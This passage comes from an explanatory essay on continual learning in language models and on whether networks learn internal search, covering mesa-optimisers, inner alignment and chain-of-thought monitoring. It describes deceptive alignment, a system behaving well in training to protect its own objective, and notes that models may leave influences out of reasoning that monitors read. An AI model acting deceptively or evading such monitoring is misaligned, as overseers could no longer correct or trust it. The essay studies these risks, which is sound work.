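Another commenter argued that Byrnes blames imitation for a limit that comes from the transformer's fixed depth, which constrains each pass however the model was trained. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state as it reads, doesn't have this limit.

One reader trained a recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing between slot machines over 50 rounds, and reported that the network went on learning successfully up to round 100. A network with fixed weights can therefore keep applying a learning method for more rounds than its training examples covered. But this method only has to remember how often it has tried each machine and the average payout, which is ten numbers for five machines. Byrnes's argument concerns learners whose knowledge takes up millions of weights. He accepts that a recurrent network with a billion-number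 state could in principle imitate such a learner, but he doesn't believe that training would ever find that network.

Results on harder tasks are easy to misread. A commenter cited a transformer that had trained on records of another agent's learning and then improved faster than that agent over 31 attempts. Byrnes replied that the records probably continued well past those attempts, to a point where the agent already played well. He compared this to watching a friend take an hour and 20 tries to beat a video game opponent, then doing it yourself in two tries because you had learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. The commenter agreed about that result. As a better test, Byrnes suggested ending the records while the agent is still mediocre and seeing whether the transformer overtakes it.

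### Context, notes and preserved reasoning

The simplest alternative to changing the weights is to put more text in the model's context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to building aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings. Context windows now exceed a million tokens, search tools can fetch older material, and a program can condense what no longer fits. But the right passage is harder to find in a longer text, and standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

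Storing new knowledge in notes takes fewer resources than updating the weights, but the notes have to be written well. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that current models aren't very good at this because it is hard to do. A model has to distinguish what it has just learned from what its weights already contained, guess how a fresh copy of itself will interpret the note, and use as few tokens as possible. Developers could train this skill directly by having a model complete one task, write notes, and attempt another task with them, with a reward that depends on both results. This would change the training method but not the architecture.

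A harness can also carry a model's reasoning from one call to the next, either in full or compressed. This is how GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score in the ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its weights. However, the rules of these games fit into brief notes and use ideas the model had already learned, such as containers, guards and mirrors.

To show what notes can't do, Byrnes imagines Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who receives a database of a thousand textbooks and must design a cheaper laser sensor. Grog looks up a safety limit for pulsed lasers but doesn't know what a laser is. He would have to study for years before the database became useful. A reader objected that language models aren't like Grog, because training has given them a grounding in almost everything people have written down. Byrnes agrees about existing subjects but argues that a model would be in Grog's position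 in a field that nobody has invented yet.

### Sutton and Javed's agents

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), they base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. They argue that an agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in.

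Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, but argues that the weights must be able to change too. He cites people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet, as their brains replace a skill that had worked for decades.

The obvious method, a training step after each new experience, tends to destroy what a network already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a tiny model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, so the input (1, 0) correctly gives 3. A new example shows that (1, 1) should give 5. The model's output is 3, so the error is 2. A training step changes each weight by its step size times the error times its input:

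| Step sizes for w₁ and w₂ | New weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4 and 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 3.1 and 1.9 | 5 | 3.1 |

Both versions learn the new example, but the one with equal step sizes gets worse at the old example. Sutton therefore wants every weight to have its own step size, which the system learns during training. Most step sizes would be tiny, to protect existing knowledge. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety that a network starts with. His algorithm for this is called continual backpropagation.

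Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed have yet to combine these methods, which they hope to do over the next couple of years. Javed says developers couldn't simply apply them to an existing model but would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

Sutton also says that the field has no example of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it, but MuZero is one. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself, such as "taking a flight" in place of thousands of small movements. MuZero predicts one move at a time, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim.

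### Turning a document into a weight update

Some methods change the weights of an existing model without fully retraining it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which has 16.8 million entries, the add-on might be the product of two smaller tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together, these two tables have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many.

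Training even a small add-on takes time. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026, uses a second network that reads a document and directly produces the add-on. This second network learns in advance how to update the model, much as a policy network's training replaces a search. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, which in his view has to build up new ways of understanding things, each resting on earlier ones. A commenter asked whether much larger add-ons, updated repeatedly, could do that. Byrnes's argument about fixed weights doesn't rule this out, because here the weights change.

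Companies already use related methods. Javed mentions the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model with data from many users. Pooling the data limits forgetting, but it doesn't let one customer teach a personal copy of the model. Dan Biderman's start-up Engram trains add-ons on customers' own documents. He told Sequoia Capital that Engram needs direct access to a model's weights, so it depends on the cooperation of those who hold them.

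An experiment discussed in *The Continual Learning Problem* shows that how much a model forgets depends heavily on which weights are changed. The model had a large bank of memory slots, and learning new facts changed only the few slots most relevant to them. Performance on earlier knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA. This supports Sutton's view that protecting most of the weights can prevent most forgetting. But the model was learning separate facts, which is much easier than learning a subject in which every concept depends on others.

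### What a new paradigm would change

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI need not be far off even if language models can't learn continually. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a* / (*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. Transformers are nine years old, so the chance that they go another three years without an equally important successor is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that one arrives in that time. An advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, has the same chance of arriving within a little over five years.

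The estimate rests on only two past discoveries, and choosing others could change it. Alexander also argues, independently of the estimate, that laboratories have little reason to risk trying new designs while larger language models keep improving. If progress stalled, they would try existing proposals, and they have the computing power to scale up whichever worked. He expects a new paradigm to start from the level language models had reached and continue improving at the same rate.

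Alexander thinks a new paradigm would extend the current trend, but Byrnes expects a sharp break that would be hard to predict from the trend. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the human brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, and that a machine using something like it could learn from scratch on about one gaming graphics card. He thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, superintelligence might be at most 30 person-years of research away.

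To explain why nobody has found this algorithm despite the rewards, Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which remained unproven despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since helped to prove it. This weakens his prediction that language models would help find a new paradigm only as ordinary research tools do.

### Architecture, training or harness?

A better harness is often enough for knowledge that a model can write down in familiar terms, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. A harness is less suited to skills that a system should keep for years, or to facts that would leave no room for anything else in the context. These skills and facts need changes to the weights. New training methods can already make some of those changes, but forgetting is the main difficulty. The memory-slot method also alters the architecture slightly, though the network around the slots can remain a transformer.

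Developers can also achieve a slow form of continual learning by training each new model on the successful work of the last. A model's discoveries could be kept in notes for a few months and then used to train its successor, so knowledge would still accumulate, though in large, infrequent steps. One of Byrnes's critics weakly bets that occasional training on a model's own reasoning will be enough. This would meet Byrnes's definition of continual learning, since the weights change, but he doubts that it would produce new concepts without human help.

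The case for a radically new architecture rests on that doubt. In March, Byrnes cited a view among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. The autumn's mathematical results show that AI can go much further beyond published work than the step or two he estimated in 2020. They don't show whether the AI invented new concepts or combined existing ones in long, unfamiliar arguments. Byrnes thinks models can do the latter without learning anything new.

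The linear algebra experiment could distinguish between the three explanations. Researchers could give one copy of the model the textbooks and notes it had written over many sessions, and train another copy on the same material. If the copy with notes could extend the subject, a good harness would be enough. If only the trained copy could, the knowledge would have to go into the weights. If both failed, the case for a different architecture would be stronger, provided that a network with another design then succeeded with the same books.

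## Why does internal search matter for alignment?

A program that compares options needs a standard for ranking them. In minimax, the standard is a line of code that scores wins, draws and losses, and a programmer can read or change it. A network that learns to search during training also acquires a standard, but nobody wrote it, and it may not be the one its developers wanted. This possibility worries researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

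### Two searches and two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues described the problem in 2019. Gradient descent searches for weights that do well on a training objective, such as reward. It may find a learned optimiser, which is a network that runs a second search whenever it acts and ranks the results by its own objective. That objective may differ from the training objective, and making the two match is called inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what the developers want.

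Suppose an agent is trained in mazes where every door is red and is rewarded for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour in every training maze, so the rewards don't distinguish between the two objectives. If later mazes have blue doors and contain red objects, an agent with the second objective will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. An agent that had failed to learn to navigate would bump into walls and do less harm.

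Training may favour substitute objectives because they save computation. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people care directly about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A substitute objective works until circumstances change. For example, a cleaning robot whose objective is to collect dust will clean floors well in training, but it might later discover that it can get more dust from a potted plant.

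Hubinger and colleagues call the most worrying case deceptive alignment. A system that has its own objective and understands that it is in training could behave as its developers want so that training does not change that objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the argument about learned optimisers from reinforcement learning to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word.

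### When training would favour an inner search

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when a learned optimiser would pay off. They measure the work of finding good behaviour in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, and the system faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Building an inner search uses up f(x) of those bits, but the search then adds x bits whenever the system acts. Each situation therefore receives

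(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a search that adds 20 bits in each situation uses 600 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, a system with rules of thumb gets 1,000/10 = 100 bits per kind, while a system with a search gets only 400/10 + 20 = 60. With 100 kinds, the rules get 10 bits per kind and the search gets 4 + 20 = 24. The two are equal at 30 kinds. Above that, the system with a search does better, because training has to be divided among all the situations while a search can focus on the current one.

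The model's most doubtful assumption is that no two situations have anything in common. In the game where players take turns removing stones from a pile, one formula works for any limit on how many stones a player may take per turn, so a hundred versions of the game need only one rule. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of their assumptions are questionable.

They list other conditions that would favour a search. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and a general method for finding routes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory helps because a search can store intermediate results in it. Predicting people may help too, since people plan, and a network that can model planning might use the same machinery for its own choices. Other conditions work against a search. A limit on computation per action favours ready-made rules, and gradient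 descent improves a network in small steps, which may not lead to a search algorithm if a partly built one is useless.

The Sokoban agent met several of the favourable conditions. It trained on many different levels, had a loop and a memory, and learned a limited form of search. Chess fits the theory less well. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network trained to play well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Chess transformers have since reached grandmaster strength. Researchers have found look-ahead in one of these networks, but nobody has found a tree search in any of them.

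### From general ability to a goal

If general intelligence requires internal search, every AGI will contain an objective for ranking options, and its developers will have to get that objective right. If rules of thumb are enough, a system could be general without such an objective. Whether search is necessary therefore affects how confident we should be that capable systems will pursue goals.

Thane Ruthenis takes the strongest position, arguing in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome, so the process can't run without an objective as its input. But Ruthenis doesn't require the objective to stay the same, which leaves a gap in the argument. A satellite navigation program searches for a route to whatever destination the driver enters and keeps no preference for that destination afterwards. A dangerous system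 would also need something that kept supplying the same unwanted objective. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

Rohin Shah questioned whether an AI's goals would be separate from its intelligence. In many arguments for catastrophe, a powerful general intelligence that will pursue any objective is given the wrong one. Shah told AI Impacts in 2019 that the trained agents of the time instead carried out heuristics that had tended to go with high reward. He expected AGI built with roughly the same techniques to be a learned optimiser, but one made of a "mishmash" of heuristics that push in a general direction. He thought such a system, like a person, could not be cleanly divided into objectives and intelligence.

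This was one of several reasons Shah very roughly estimated a 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. When the interviewers asked why a mishmash would be safer, he said he didn't know that it was, but the idea made him less confident in the original arguments. He also suspected that such a system would be easier to correct.

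Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues in *Selection vs Control* that a system can be dangerous without searching. A selection process tries out many options, gets feedback on each and outputs the best. A controller takes only one path through the world, and each action changes what it can do next. A thermostat is a controller that does no selection. A guided missile may do none either, if it tracks its target with a simple model of the world and calculates its course from a formula instead of comparing possible courses. A chess program is a controller that uses selection, because it chooses each move in a real game by trying out moves in simulated ones.

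Demski describes such a missile as explicitly reasoning about how to reach its objective, a broader use of the phrase that doesn't require comparing options. A missile that compares nothing can still hit the wrong target, so Demski thinks a controller without search might be severely misaligned, though not by explicitly planning to betray its developers. Demski adds that nobody understands learned optimisers well enough to be confident about this. On this view, evidence that networks run on rules of thumb would ease worries about planned deception much more than worries about systems that competently do the wrong thing.

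### Redirecting the search

An internal search might also make a system easier to align. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes finding the part of a network that searches and the network's own representation of a suitable goal, such as what the user intends, then connecting the two. Developers would then set the objective directly, which would eliminate the problem of inner alignment. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. The method also works only if the network's concepts match human ones well enough and its search accepts different goals.

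Wentworth defended the last assumption in a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He described a kind of search that first solves an easier problem, ignoring most of the constraints, and then uses the solution to guide work on the full one. He thought critics instead pictured search as generating complete plans and throwing most of them away. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket starts with time, the tightest constraint, by looking for a gap in their calendar, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests directions to try first. This works wherever the exit is, so one search procedure can serve many goals.

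Such a procedure can also call itself to solve subproblems. For example, a route search that accepts any destination can find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento as part of finding one from Los Angeles to Seattle. Wentworth expects training to favour one compact, reusable procedure over many specialised ones.

In a comment, Ivan Vendrov objected that the argument from self-calling applies only to networks with loops, which ordinary transformers lack. Reasoning models have since weakened this objection, because a transformer that writes out its reasoning runs in a loop. Vendrov also doubted that training favours compact programs. If it did, researchers should be able to compress a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but performance dropped sharply when models were compressed below about half their size. Even so, the essay made Vendrov substantially more inclined to expect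 inner search.

Shah had a different objection to redirecting the search. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the selection happens when those plans are proposed, and changing the final ranking may not help. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, whose search relies on specialised rules for judging who is winning. Those rules would be useless if its goal were changed to keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answered that a general search could generate new rules of thumb for each goal.

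After a long exchange, Shah accepted that redirection could plausibly work on a network that uses one general search for many subproblems, if developers changed the goal only at the top level. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role.

### Objectives found in trained networks

The Sokoban agent is the clearest example of an internal objective that differs from the training reward, because the reward penalised longer routes but the agent ignores length when it ranks them. Taufeeque and colleagues also made the agent take an alternative action in 88.1% of tests by editing the channels that represent its plans for box and agent movements. These edits changed the agent's moves but not its goal, so they don't test Wentworth's proposal. A closer test would be to write a false target into the channels that mark target squares and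 see whether the agent pushes a box there.

Leela's chess network looks more like Shah's mishmash, because a learned preference for safe play can override a winning move that earlier layers found. Anthropic's researchers redirected Claude 3.5 Haiku on a small scale by inserting rhyme words into its activations, but each word served as a goal for only one line of verse.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a goal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through text mazes. They trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. The probes located the goal to within two squares on average, even on a 15×15 grid, but recovered the walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many mistakes therefore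 seem to come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a different goal.

Plans were harder for the probes to identify. After the model had reasoned in text, a probe identified its next move 66.5% of the time. Before the written reasoning, a probe identified the first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The researchers also replaced activations with those from a maze where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's behaviour didn't change when they did this in one layer, at the positions the probes had read. It changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions. The probes found information about a goal, but the experiments didn't show that this information determines the model's moves.

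Arghal and colleagues also placed keys in mazes without locked doors. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and when one of two equally short routes contained a key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This behavior resembles that of the agent that heads for red objects, but a simple learned attraction to keys would explain it just as well as an internal search with the wrong objective would.

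Such results are harder to interpret because "search" is a vague concept. *Searching for Search* points out that researchers don't know exactly what the term covers, and that possible search algorithms are far more varied than the familiar examples. A network could therefore contain a search that nobody recognises.

### Where people can read the reasoning

When an outside program does the searching, engineers can inspect every option it considered and the rule that ranked them. When a language model searches in text, a person or another program can check the text for signs of an unwanted goal before the model acts. This monitoring is imperfect because models sometimes leave out what influenced their answers. It is most useful for tasks too long for a single pass through the network, and models could leave more out as they learn to do more in each pass. Outsiders may also be unable to read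 the text, as ARC Prize found with GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning.

Activations are much harder to monitor. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels in a small network, even though its design follows the layout of the board, which told them where to look. Shah expected activations to become easier to interpret as systems improved, because capable systems would learn concepts that people also use. For example, he imagined finding a neuron that detects whether one person in a conversation is deceiving another. He described this expectation as an intuition, and if it is right, it would help more with recognising concepts than with following a chain of reasoning.

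Tools that reveal only part of a model's reasoning could still be useful. Redirecting a search requires tools good enough to find both the search and its goal. But Shah preferred methods that can use weaker evidence, such as signs that a model is thinking about making a pathogen, even if nobody can reconstruct its whole plan.

Designs that reason in activations, such as looped models and continuous thoughts, would remove some of the text that monitors now read. Looped models have so far shown little consistent advantage over larger models or longer written answers when each uses the same amount of computation. Developers who keep the reasoning in text therefore seem to give up little performance for now. If a design that reasons in activations became more successful, they would have to choose between performance and being able to check what the model is doing.
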